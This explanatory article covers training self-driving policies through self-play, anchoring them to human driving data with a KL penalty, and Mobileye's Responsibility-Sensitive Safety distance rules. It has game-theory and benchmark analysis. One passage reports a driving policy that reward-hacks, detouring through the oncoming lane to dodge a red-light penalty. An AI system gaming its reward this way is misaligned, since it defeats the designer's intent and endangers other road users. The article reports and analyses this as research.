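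The team set up 63 conflicts between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The cars would have collided if both had held their speed. The policy drove both cars and avoided every collision, but the main-road car yielded in 59% of the conflicts and the side-road car in only 41%. When the team hid the give-way lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one conflict, where the side-road car yielded instead of going first. There is no sign that the policy used the lines.

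The reward had no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because the Tartu map does not distinguish them from give-way signs and the team did not want its car to stop where it had no one to yield to. As a result, the policy ran many stop signs in CARLA. In 62% of the 117 violations the team watched, there was no other car to yield to. In 24%, the policy yielded but stopped before or after the sign, and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

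The reward included a penalty for running red lights, but the policy sometimes avoided it. Of 110 red-light violations that the team examined, about 84% came from a difference in definitions. The car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, and CARLA still counts that as a violation if the car is not fully in the junction. In the other 16%, the car pulled into the oncoming lane, drove past the end of the stop line and entered the junction on red. This avoided the penalty because the simulator penalized a car only for touching the line, and the line covered only the lane leading into the junction.

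The published weights show why the detour can score better. At the team's strict test settings, the policy loses 1 point for crossing the line and up to 0.025 points for every tenth of a second it faces the wrong way along a lane. If the simulator judges direction by the lane the car is in, two seconds in the oncoming lane carry a penalty of about 0.5 points, half the penalty for crossing the line. The detour is worse than running the light because it adds the risk of a head-on collision, but it loses fewer points. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a policy raises its score in a way the designer did not intend.

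Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. They point out that GIGAFLOW's policy hardly ever ran red lights, although its penalty was, as far as they could tell, very similar. A policy may not find a loophole in its reward, which makes such flaws harder to spot in testing.

When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, drove across in front of the person in 15%, and drove across behind them in 71%. Sisask and colleagues count driving behind the pedestrian as yielding, which brings the total to 85%, but pedestrians might not consider it yielding because the car didn't stop. Pedestrians in training followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the policy could not learn how its approach affects them.

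Other habits came closer to human ones. In 128 scenes where the car began in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes in time in all but one. For left turns, however, it changed lanes only one to three seconds before the turn, which gives nearby drivers little warning.

### A game of who goes first

A small game helps explain the yielding results. One car approaches a junction on the main road and another on the side road, and each either goes or waits. Using invented figures, suppose each car loses 1 point if it waits while the other goes, 3 if both wait, and 100 if they collide. The table lists the main-road car's result first.

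| | Side-road car goes | Side-road car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Main-road car goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −1 |
| **Main-road car waits** | −1, 0 | −3, −3 |

"Main road first" is what game theorists call an equilibrium, because neither driver gains by departing from it alone. If the side-road car expects the other to go, it scores −1 by waiting and −100 by going. If the main-road car expects the other to wait, it scores 0 by going and −3 by waiting. The same reasoning with the roads exchanged makes "side road first" an equilibrium too. The pair loses 1 point in total either way, so neither equilibrium is better by total reward.

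Early luck can settle the matter. Let $q$ be the probability that the other car goes. Going then earns $-100q$ on average, and waiting earns $-q-3(1-q)=2q-3$. Going is therefore better only if

$$q < \frac{3}{102} \approx 3\%$$

At the start of training, cars on both roads go often and crash, so both learn to wait. Suppose the side-road cars become timid first, and go less than 3% of the time. The main-road cars now do better by going, and once they go regularly, the side-road cars have good reason to keep waiting. If the main-road cars had become timid first, the opposite rule would have formed. In the traffic simulations in *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022), separate training runs at the same intersection produced different orders of right of way, which the paper calls "driving cultures".

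A policy that learned "side road first" will clash with people who follow "main road first". When the policy's car is on the side road and the human is on the main road, both go, and each loses 100 points. When they swap places, both wait, and each loses 3. If the two situations are equally common, the policy's car loses an average of 51.5 points per encounter, compared with 0.5 among copies of itself. Its convention is alien in the sense that it works well only among drivers unlike any human.

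Drivers in real encounters have more chance to avoid a crash than the game allows, because they watch each other for several seconds and can brake. A policy with a convention unfamiliar to humans would often avoid the crash, but with a late stop or a near miss. The game also simplifies Tartu's result. The policy there followed neither rule consistently, and its choice must have depended on something other than the give-way line, perhaps the layout or the angle of approach. Both cars ran the same policy, so they usually agreed on which should go first. A human who obeyed the line would have agreed with the policy in 41% of the conflicts.

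The Tartu policy failed in both of the ways seen in the game when it drove among CARLA's scripted cars. Two of its 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop. Elsewhere, it pulled out to pass a car and met an oncoming one, and it and the oncoming car stopped and stayed there.

None of this arises in Go, where self-play had its most famous success. As Lerer and Peysakhovich explain, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that self-play has converged on is safe against any opponent. An opponent with strange habits can only hurt itself. On the road, both drivers lose if their habits clash, so this guarantee does not hold.

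### More practice with the same partners

In May 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether a longer training run would fix the problem. They used BehaviorBench, a benchmark that puts the same policy into eight kinds of traffic, including copies of a self-play policy, cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a model trained on human recordings, plain replay of recorded traffic, and drivers with aggressive, normal or cautious reward weights.

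The policies trained for up to 100 billion steps of driving experience and were tested along the way on 1,000 highly interactive scenes. With the plain reward, a policy almost never caused a collision among self-play cars, but it caused about ten times as many among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model. More self-play made the policy better at driving with itself but did not steadily lower its collision rate among the Intelligent Driver Model cars. The gap was even wider with a richer reward that included terms for comfort and lane keeping.

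Collision rates are stronger evidence here than the benchmark's overall scores, which also count goals reached, comfort and position in the lane. The self-play policy's overall score fell 22%, from 59.5 among self-play cars to 46.7 among rule-following ones. But much of that fall reflects harder traffic, because a rule-based planner and an imitation policy, neither of which had trained with self-play cars, each dropped by about 17% between the same two kinds of traffic. The self-play policy had learned to negotiate, though less well with cars unlike those it had trained with, and it still outscored the other two in every kind of traffic on these scenes.

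Self-play may not be necessary for a strong result. *DriveZero* (2026) compared it with training a single car among replayed and rule-following traffic and found no consistent advantage for self-play across six tests.

### Whether varied rewards are enough

Distelzweig and colleagues accept that GIGAFLOW addresses their finding by randomising the reward weights. A policy that meets reckless, timid and lawless drivers in training cannot rely on everyone driving as it does. The Tartu data show that the weights do produce different drivers. Cars with a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of collisions, though only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs of cars would include one. The drawbacks, according to Distelzweig and colleagues, are that the method needs enormous amounts of training and that someone still has to choose the range of weights.

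The policy with the best results on BehaviorBench so far was also first trained with varied rewards. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) went back to an earlier moment in each of its failed drives and let it try again in styles from cautious to aggressive. If a retry reached the goal without causing a new accident for another vehicle or making one happen sooner, they trained the policy to drive that way in its normal style. With 1% more training experience, it had the best results in all eight kinds of traffic.

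With limited training experience, the same variety can reduce performance. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained a small imitation of GIGAFLOW with three random weights. It reached its goal without a collision in 94.7% of cases, compared with 99.3% for ordinary self-play. They call this loss a "diversity tax", because one network has to learn many conflicting aims. Their imitation had about 1/700 of GIGAFLOW's experience, so a larger run might avoid the loss. In their own method, half the cars earn extra reward for making their neighbours uncertain, and the other half learn to cope. This method reached 99.4% and beat ordinary self-play by a wider margin on two datasets it had not trained on (99.1% against 98.0%, and 82.4% against 78.0%).

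This kind of variety mainly teaches a policy not to trust other drivers. In the yielding game, waiting becomes the better choice once more than 3% of opponents go regardless. A policy trained among reckless drivers should therefore crash less with humans whose convention it does not share. It should also get stuck more often, since careful humans wait too. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that most of the remaining failures of well-trained self-play policies are timeouts, in which the car keeps yielding or sits in a deadlock.

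A policy can learn to be wary without learning which road has priority. The Tartu policy, trained with random weights, still gave way on the wrong road more often than not. Marvi and colleagues warn that their policy might not respect right of way because their reward omits it. Right of way could be added to the reward, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car has yielded at a line. They suggest learning such behaviour from people instead, as Cornelisse and colleagues did by adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play.

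## Self-play corrected by thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues set out to measure how much human driving data a self-play policy needs to become compatible with human drivers. They rewarded the policy only for arriving safely, without GIGAFLOW's extra reward terms. Self-play with so little guidance can settle on conventions that no human follows. They therefore added a penalty for departing from a small sample of recorded human driving, and called the method spiced self-play.

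The sample came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic scenes. Thirty minutes of driving is 200 scenes, or 0.04% of the training set. From each scene, the team copied only the driving of the car that recorded it, because its movement data are the cleanest. An expert driver was steering that car by hand.

### The anchor and the penalty

In the first stage of training, the team fits a behavioural clone to the sample. This clone, called the anchor, is a poor driver. Placed among replayed traffic, the 30-minute anchor reached its destination without an accident in only 37% of scenes. The team then freezes it and trains a second network from scratch by self-play. In every situation that the second network reaches, the anchor supplies a probability for each action a person might take, and training minimises the loss

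$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\rho_{\pi_\theta}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\tau$ is the anchor and $o$ is what the car observes. The first term comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. The second term is the penalty, averaged over $\rho_{\pi_\theta}$, the situations the policy reaches through its own driving, and weighted by $\lambda$, which is set at 0.075. With $\lambda=0$ the method is ordinary self-play.

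The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}$$

It is zero when they are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose a car approaches a narrow gap and can wait or go. The anchor waits with probability 0.9. A policy that waits with probability 0.2 pays

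$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx 1.15\text{ nats}$$

while one that waits with probability 0.7 pays about 0.12. Multiplied by $\lambda$, these add 0.086 and 0.009 to the loss. The policy can thus drift a little from human habit almost for free, but a reversal of the habit costs about ten times as much.

The order of the two distributions matters because the sum weights each action by the anchor's probability, which makes the penalty large when the policy drops something that people do. A policy that waits only once in 10,000 times incurs a penalty of about 8 nats, and the penalty has no upper limit. The penalty also preserves human errors. If the anchor's 10% chance of going reflects misjudgements by the recorded drivers, a policy that corrects them by cutting the chance to 0.1% still incurs a penalty of 0.37 nats. The policy will drop the error only if the reward gained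 outweighs the penalty.

The imitation term in Waymo's mixed objective covered only situations from the recordings. An anchor produces an output for every situation, though that output may be poor in situations very different from its 200 scenes.

### The 2024 version

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) had already tried this penalty, also with 30 minutes of human driving, in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They called their method human-regularised PPO (HR-PPO). They observed that a self-play car meets only copies of itself, so it can learn to pass much closer to others than human comfort and reaction times allow.

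In 10,000 unseen scenes, each policy drove one car while the others followed their recorded paths. Plain self-play collided in 27% of cases and HR-PPO in 15%. The clone collided about as often as HR-PPO but reached its destination only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for HR-PPO. The difference between HR-PPO and plain self-play was greatest where paths crossed. On the training scenes, plain self-play collided in 40–65% of cases in which the car's path crossed at least one other.

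The recordings were noisy, and replaying the human actions in the simulator took the car off the road more than 12% of the time. Policies trained with the penalty left the road in only 2–4% of cases when driving among copies of themselves in the training scenes. Cornelisse and Vinitsky concluded that reinforcement learning can correct many of the anchor's mistakes. It did not correct all of them, since policies trained with a stronger penalty left the road more often.

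Their simulator was slow, and the policy got only about 140 million steps of experience in 200 scenes. The 2026 version had 20 billion steps, equal to 63 years of driving, in up to 50,000 scenes. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, which was fast enough for the team to vary the amount of human data and compare the results.

### Fewer collisions, more departures from the road

Cornelisse and colleagues tested each policy in 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed traffic. They counted a collision as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. They compared the policies with versions of SMART, an imitation model of traffic, trained on different amounts of data. The version with the most data learned from all 500,000 training scenes and then trained further on its own simulated driving. Those scenes contain 52 days of driving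 by the recording cars, or roughly five times as much counting the surrounding road users, from whom the model also learned.

| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Plain self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
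| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Self-play with thirty minutes of human driving data led to at-fault collisions at a third of the rate for plain self-play, and less than half the rate for the imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving. More data made little difference to that rate. With only ten minutes, the policy collided more often overall than one trained with no human data.

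The last column is less favourable to the method: with 30 minutes of data, the spiced policy arrived without colliding or leaving the road in 96.8% of scenes, compared with 96.7% for plain self-play. The spiced policy caused fewer collisions but left the road more than twice as often. The recordings may be partly responsible. When the team replayed the human drives using the simulator's limited set of steering and speed steps, 1.2% of them left the road, close to the spiced policy's 1.4%, and a penalty that preserves human habits would also preserve these errors.

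The spiced policy's collisions were also less severe. The team measured severity by how much a collision changes the car's velocity, which is a strong predictor of injury. The change exceeded 15 mph in 23.3% of plain self-play's at-fault collisions and 2.0% of the spiced policy's. By the team's formula, a car that hits a stationary car of equal mass must be travelling at about 27 mph (44 km/h) to reach that threshold. The 2.0% appears to be a single crash. The team lists 62 at-fault collisions for the spiced policy, but the published percentages fit 1 crash in 51 and no whole number out of 62. Even so, the difference from 23.3% is too large to be explained by chance.

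The thirty minutes covers only the driving that the anchor copied. Self-play also took its road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, totaling 125 hours. Having many scenes mattered a great deal. With the same 30-minute anchor but only 10 scenes for self-play, the at-fault collision rate was 14%. Maps and positions are much cheaper to collect than clean driving data, but they contain some information about how people drove. Each destination is where a recorded road user was at the end of the scene, so it shows which way that person turned and how far they got.

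### The most humanlike policy was not the safest

The team also scored the policies on Waymo's realism benchmark. Plain self-play scored 0.680, spiced self-play 0.725 and the 52-day imitation model 0.755. Cornelisse found that exact copies of the recorded human drives scored 0.820 rather than 1, and a random policy 0.454, on a set of scenes cleaned of labelling errors. If those limits roughly apply here, 30 minutes of human data closed about a third of the gap between plain self-play and recorded driving, and the imitation model scored a little over halfway between the two. GIGAFLOW's 0.62 isn't comparable because it came from the 2023 version of the benchmark, which has a lower ceiling.

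The imitation model therefore drove most like the recorded people, yet it caused more than twice as many collisions as the spiced policy. The extra collisions had little effect on its benchmark score. Collisions and departures from the road each count for a quarter of the score, so a policy that collides in four more scenes out of a hundred loses only about 0.01. A modest improvement in matching human speeds easily makes up for that.

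The benchmark can also give humanlike driving a lower score. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and the paper's policy continued along the road. The policy's score for using the road fell, although it never left the road and many drivers would have gone straight on.

SPACeR, developed at Applied Intuition, also anchors self-play to human driving, but with a much stronger anchor. The anchor is a version of SMART that was trained on the full Waymo dataset and observes the whole scene. The policy that learns from it has about a fiftieth as many parameters and observes only its own surroundings. In this team's tests, plain self-play scored 0.710 for realism, HR-PPO 0.716 and SPACeR 0.741. The anchor scored 0.766, but it collided and left the road more often than the SPACeR policy. Two teams thus found that an imitation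 model led on realism but trailed on safety.

That result compares different training methods, so it does not show that driving more like a human makes a car less safe. The imitation model trained on far less experience, about 225 million recorded steps compared with 20 billion simulated steps for self-play, and it did not train alongside other learning agents. Adding the anchor to self-play both improved realism and reduced at-fault collisions.

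SPACeR also takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from policy to anchor:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\tau(a\mid o)}$$

The sum now weights each action by the policy's own probability, so the penalty falls mainly on actions that people almost never take. In the narrow-gap example, a policy that never goes receives a penalty of only $\ln(1/0.9)\approx 0.11$ nats, while in the spiced version its penalty would be infinite. SPACeR's direction penalizes a policy less for dropping either a human error or a harmless human alternative. The two systems differ in too many other ways for their results to show which direction is better.

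Cornelisse and colleagues found that realism stopped improving beyond 30 minutes of data, and they suspect that the quality of the anchor limited it. SPACeR's results only partly support this. Its large anchor did better than HR-PPO's simple clone, but when Chang and colleagues used one a tenth of the size, which scored 0.636 by itself, the resulting policy still reached 0.732. They describe the anchor as a soft guide to human driving rather than something the policy should match.

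### Arriving on time and arriving fast

Plain self-play finished its drives in 38 steps (3.8 seconds) on average and spiced self-play in 64, while the recorded scenes last about 90. The policies drive fast because the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so arriving after $t$ steps is worth $0.99^t$, which is 0.68 after 38 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.40 after 90. The reward doesn't penalize speed unless it leads to a crash, so the policy learns to drive as fast as it safely can.

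Most of the difference from human driving was in this timing. Plain self-play was on average 13.3 m ahead of or behind the recorded driver along the route, but only 2.4 m to one side. The anchor cut these errors to 5.6 m and 1.3 m. Cornelisse and colleagues describe the human habit as satisficing, which means accepting a good enough result instead of seeking the best one. People try to arrive on time rather than as early as possible.

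The recordings are better evidence for the claim about pace than for the claim about motive. A "destination" in these scenes is only the point where a nine-second clip ended, and the drivers were collecting data for Waymo, so they may have been less hurried than commuters. Still, the finding shows that the reward left something out. A designer who rewards reaching the destination and applies a discount also rewards getting there as soon as possible, perhaps without meaning to. The slower pace probably also explains much of the drop in severe crashes, because a slower car hits things with less force.

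Chang and colleagues dealt with the hurry more directly, by removing the reward for reaching the destination. They could do this because anchoring the policy to human driving was enough to keep the car moving at a human pace. Realism rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.74. A separate reward for each action to which the anchor assigned a high probability was much less useful than the KL penalty. Used alone, this reward made the policy repeat the most common action and lose the variety found among human drivers.

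### Stand-ins for human drivers

All of these tests use recordings or programs in place of people. The replayed drivers cannot react, as in Waymo's 2022 experiments, and a policy can learn to suit such traffic. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained a single car among replayed drivers, it caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes with them, a lower rate than any spiced policy achieved. It caused collisions in 0.8–1.2% of scenes when driving among copies of itself. A low collision rate among replayed drivers is therefore weak evidence that a policy can coordinate with people who respond.

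The team also tested the policies on the 200 scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed other paths most often. Spiced policies trained on at least 30 minutes of human data caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of these drives, and plain self-play in 4.9%. The 52-day imitation model, at 2.7%, was now level with the spiced policies but completed far fewer drives. Some collisions were almost unavoidable because a replayed car cut in abruptly. The team also attributes collisions to the training data, since most scenes contain little interaction and the policy seldom practises difficult encounters.

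In the same 200 scenes, the team replaced the replayed cars with ones that follow the Intelligent Driver Model and so brake for a car ahead. The spiced policies' lead nearly vanished. The policy trained with 30 minutes of human data reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 89.0% of drives, compared with 89.3% for plain self-play, though it still caused somewhat fewer collisions (2.8% against 3.8%). These rule-following cars are not good models of people either, but the result suggests that part of the benefit seen with replay came from avoiding cars that could not react.

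In September 2026, Wei and colleagues published an outside test of an adapted version of the penalty. They added it to a policy that had already finished 100 billion steps of self-play and compared the result with the same amount of further self-play without the penalty. Averaged over eight kinds of traffic, the penalty raised the BehaviorBench score from 68.2 to 69.9 on randomly chosen tasks and made no difference on highly interactive ones, where both versions scored 58.7. When the other traffic was replayed human drivers, the penalty lowered the score on random tasks from 66.1 to 62.7 and raised it on interactive ones from 53.5 to 55.7. The test is not a full replication, because the original method applies the penalty from the start of training. Adding human data after self-play has already shaped the policy's behavior may be less effective.

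Sisask and colleagues hoped that human data could teach their Tartu policy to yield at a give-way line. Cornelisse and colleagues' spiced policy could not have learned that rule in the form Sisask's team needs, because its listed inputs include lanes, painted lines and road edges but no give-way signs, stop signs or traffic lights. At most, it could learn who usually goes first from the shape of the junction and the movements of other cars. Cornelisse and colleagues report that spiced policies keep longer following distances, avoid cutting in and yield at junctions, but they base this on watching videos and did not count who gave way to whom. They ran every test in simulation and leave open how well the results would carry over to a real road.

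## Mobileye's formula for a safe distance

Engineers can also program rules such as yielding directly into the car, instead of relying on a policy to learn them. The clearest attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel bought the same year. They tried to express mathematically the duty of care, which is the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others.

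Mobileye wanted a formula because test driving can't practically show that a car is safe enough. People have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and the team thought society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. The team also doubted that simulation could replace road testing. A new policy may do something odd that confuses human drivers, and a simulator that was accurate for earlier policies may not reproduce that confusion. The same objection applies to the simulated tests of self-play.

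### The five rules

RSS formalizes five rules of common sense:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Under the third rule, a green light gives a car priority, but if that car has room to stop, it must still brake for another car stuck in the junction. A car without priority must normally be able to stop before it reaches the other road, but it may pull out if the car with priority has enough room to brake behind it.

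This could serve as the test of yielding that Sisask and colleagues lacked for their Tartu policy, though it needs a map that marks which road has priority. The test is also looser than everyday manners, because a car can pass it even after pulling out and making another driver brake, which that driver would hardly call yielding.

### Deriving the gap

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a distance "sufficient" to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead suddenly slows or stops, but it gives no figure. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model calculates one from a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as possible while the rear car is still speeding up.

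Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars. During its reaction time $\rho$, the rear car accelerates at up to $a$ and covers $v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2$. Its speed is then $v_r+\rho a$. It brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$, which takes a further $(v_r+\rho a)^2/2b_{\min}$. Meanwhile the front car, braking at no more than $b_{\max}$, stops in $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$. The gap at the start has to cover the difference:

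$$d_{\min}=\max\Big\{0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big\}$$

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 s, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The table gives the safe gap for three assumed braking rates of the rear car.

| Rear car brakes at | Distance while reacting | Rear braking distance | Front braking distance | Required gap | Gap in time |
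|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 10.4 m | 57.8 m | 25.0 m | 43 m | 2.2 s |
| 6 m/s² | 10.4 m | 38.5 m | 25.0 m | 24 m | 1.2 s |
| 8 m/s² | 10.4 m | 28.9 m | 25.0 m | 14 m | 0.7 s |

The reaction accounts for only about 10 m in each row. Most of the 43 m comes from assuming that the rear car will brake half as hard as the car ahead.

### Human gaps and the drivers who fill them

In *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, Althoff and Lösch studied video recordings of some 8,500 vehicles on a Los Angeles highway and a boulevard. They assumed that all cars brake equally hard, so at equal speeds the safe gap equals the follower's reaction time, which they set at 2 s for a human. By this measure, the gap was too short in 61% of records on the highway and 52% on the boulevard. In about 16% of the boulevard records, the gap was less than half the safe distance, or under roughly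 1 s.

People therefore keep a gap shorter than 2.2 s more than half the time, and 1.2 s is well within the human range. Other drivers are more likely to cut into the longer gap. A 5 m car that moves into the middle of a 43 m gap has 19 m in front of it and 19 m behind, or nearly a second each way, which many drivers already accept. In a 24 m gap it would have less than half a second each way. After someone cuts in, the automated car has to drop back 24 m to widen its gap from 19 m to 43 m again, which opens a space for the next driver.

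Althoff and Lösch tested this worry and concluded that a quick-reacting car need not suffer from it. They supposed that an automated car drove as each recorded human did but reacted in 0.3 s. Its gap would have been too short in only 1–3% of records. Just after another vehicle had merged in front, this rose to 11–14%, compared with 48–79% for a human with a 2 s reaction time. But the result assumes that both cars brake equally hard, in which case the automated car needs a gap of only 6 m at 20 m/s. A car that must allow for braking only half as hard as the one ahead needs several times that distance, however fast it reacts.

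A short gap does not stop other drivers from merging either. In about a quarter of the recorded merges, the gap was already too short to be safe for a human driver.

### What the guarantee covers

RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Each car's duty depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If one car closes in on another from behind, the rear car must brake. If a car drifts in from the next lane, it must stop moving sideways. Each car works out its duties towards every other car separately and obeys the strictest, so the duties do not conflict.

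The proof goes step by step through time. Two cars start at a safe distance and cannot collide unless that distance first becomes unsafe. When it does, there is by definition still just enough room for the required response, which continues until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The argument then repeats. So if every road user follows the rules, nobody collides, a state that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call utopia. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since given a computer-checked proof for following distance.

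The guarantee assumes that the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$, that the rear car's brakes deliver at least $b_{\min}$, and that the car measures distances and speeds correctly. The formula also compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough if the front car has the better brakes, as the original proof assumes, but not otherwise. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) adds a condition for cars that would collide while both were still braking.

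Althoff and Lösch give an example of such a case. A car at 30 m/s with strong brakes (10 m/s²) follows 20 m behind a car at 20 m/s with weak brakes (3 m/s²), and reacts after one second. If the rear car holds its speed while reacting, the original formula requires a gap of only 8 m. It therefore counts 20 m as safe, since the rear car would stop well short of where the front car stops. But the cars would collide after about 1.8 seconds, while both are still moving.

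### Blame without the fewest crashes

A car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require only that a self-driving car never cause a crash. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the required response.

A driver can meet that standard and still have avoidable crashes. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian is waiting at a red light beside a crossing. The car has priority, so it may drive at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay put. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible.

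With the 6 m/s² braking from the example above, a car at 50 km/h needs about 27 m to stop and one at 30 km/h about 13 m. If the pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the faster car hits them and the slower one does not, but neither car is to blame under RSS. A reward that penalizes every collision would favor slowing down. Sometimes nobody is at fault under RSS, such as when the car ahead swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. The car behind may hit the stationary vehicle despite having followed every rule.

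The fifth rule narrows the difference, since a blameless car must still avoid a crash if it can. Mobileye allows the car to break traffic law to do so, but not to cause another crash, even one that looks milder. It argues that the car cannot judge severity well enough, since there may be a baby in the back seat of the other car. The company adds that society could choose to allow a milder crash in place of a worse one and assign all the blame to whoever started the chain of events.

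### Who chooses the numbers

The five rules are hard to object to, but they do not determine how a car drives until someone sets their parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and wanted regulators to choose the values. If the rear car assumed that the front car could brake infinitely hard, it would have to treat every car ahead as standing still, and traffic could not flow. Assuming a low braking limit lets cars drive closer together, but the distance no longer guarantees safety if the front car brakes harder than that.

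Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, takes braking values of 4 and 8 m/s² from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. It notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². Using that value for the front car would lengthen the 43 m gap to about 51 m. Intel warns that a wide spread between the two braking values makes driving so defensive that a car cannot join dense traffic.

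Intel's suggested starting values add a one-second reaction time and acceleration of 3.5 m/s². At 30 m/s they require a gap of 116 m, or 3.9 s. Yet when the 2017 paper considered whether a car should always be ready for a stationary vehicle hidden behind the one in front, it dismissed a 1.5 s gap at that speed as impractical, noting that people on highways commonly keep much less. Intel calls its values conservative and open to change. The sideways rule has a similar problem. If the limits on sideways acceleration and braking are equal, two cars can pass in adjacent lanes only if the limit is so low that a lane change takes almost eight seconds.

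Weather widens the range further. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated required gaps from 1.4 m, when a car with excellent brakes follows one with poor grip, to 727 m, when a car on ice follows one on a good surface. Always keeping the worst-case gap would be intolerable on a dry summer day. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hills, each with its own values and proof. The car must then recognize which region it is in, and the proofs don't cover the case where it gets this wrong. Their criticism carries some weight because Intel funded the work and one of the three worked there.

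Mobileye answers the charge of over-caution by saying the formula's values can be tuned by country and situation, which it presents as a way to win acceptance from societies and regulators. It describes the first rule as a mathematical version of the "two-second rule" from driving school. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019), in *Vision Zero*, also proposed braking gently as soon as the gap becomes too short. Ordinary emergency braking starts only when a collision is one or two seconds away at the current closing speed, so a car at 10 m/s could drive 3 cm behind one at 9.99 m/s without triggering it. Early, gentle braking is less likely to startle the driver behind, but it does not address the concern that the gaps encourage other drivers to cut in.

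The proof does not cover perception errors, because a car cannot keep its distance from something it has not detected. Mobileye addresses this by having at least two independent sensing systems able to detect any object. *Vision Zero* acknowledges that missed objects and failed hardware would still cause crashes. It estimates that driver assistance based on RSS could eliminate 99% of accidents, assuming such failures occur in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations. It considers a 1% failure rate far too high for a self-driving car.

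### Fitting the formula to people

Some researchers have tried to take the RSS parameters from human driving. *AV Safety Metrics* (Elli, 2021) used three hours of recordings of over 30,000 vehicles on Los Angeles freeways. Elli's team at Intel looked for the values that brought the RSS distance closest to the distances drivers kept, with extra constraints to separate ordinary following from the 0.15% of cases with hard braking. The fitted reaction time was 1.92 s, which she replaced with an assumed 0.5 s for an automated car. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as a way to calibrate RSS without relying on large amounts of crash data.

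Fitting of this kind is close to imitation learning with four adjustable numbers. If most drivers follow too closely, the fitted formula will tend to count that as safe. Values that come from elsewhere can cause the opposite problem. Results in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) imply that when a car slows on a highway, the car behind is nearly always closer than the RSS distance. Using that distance as a check would therefore flag nearly every driver in this situation, which is of little use for picking out the dangerous ones.

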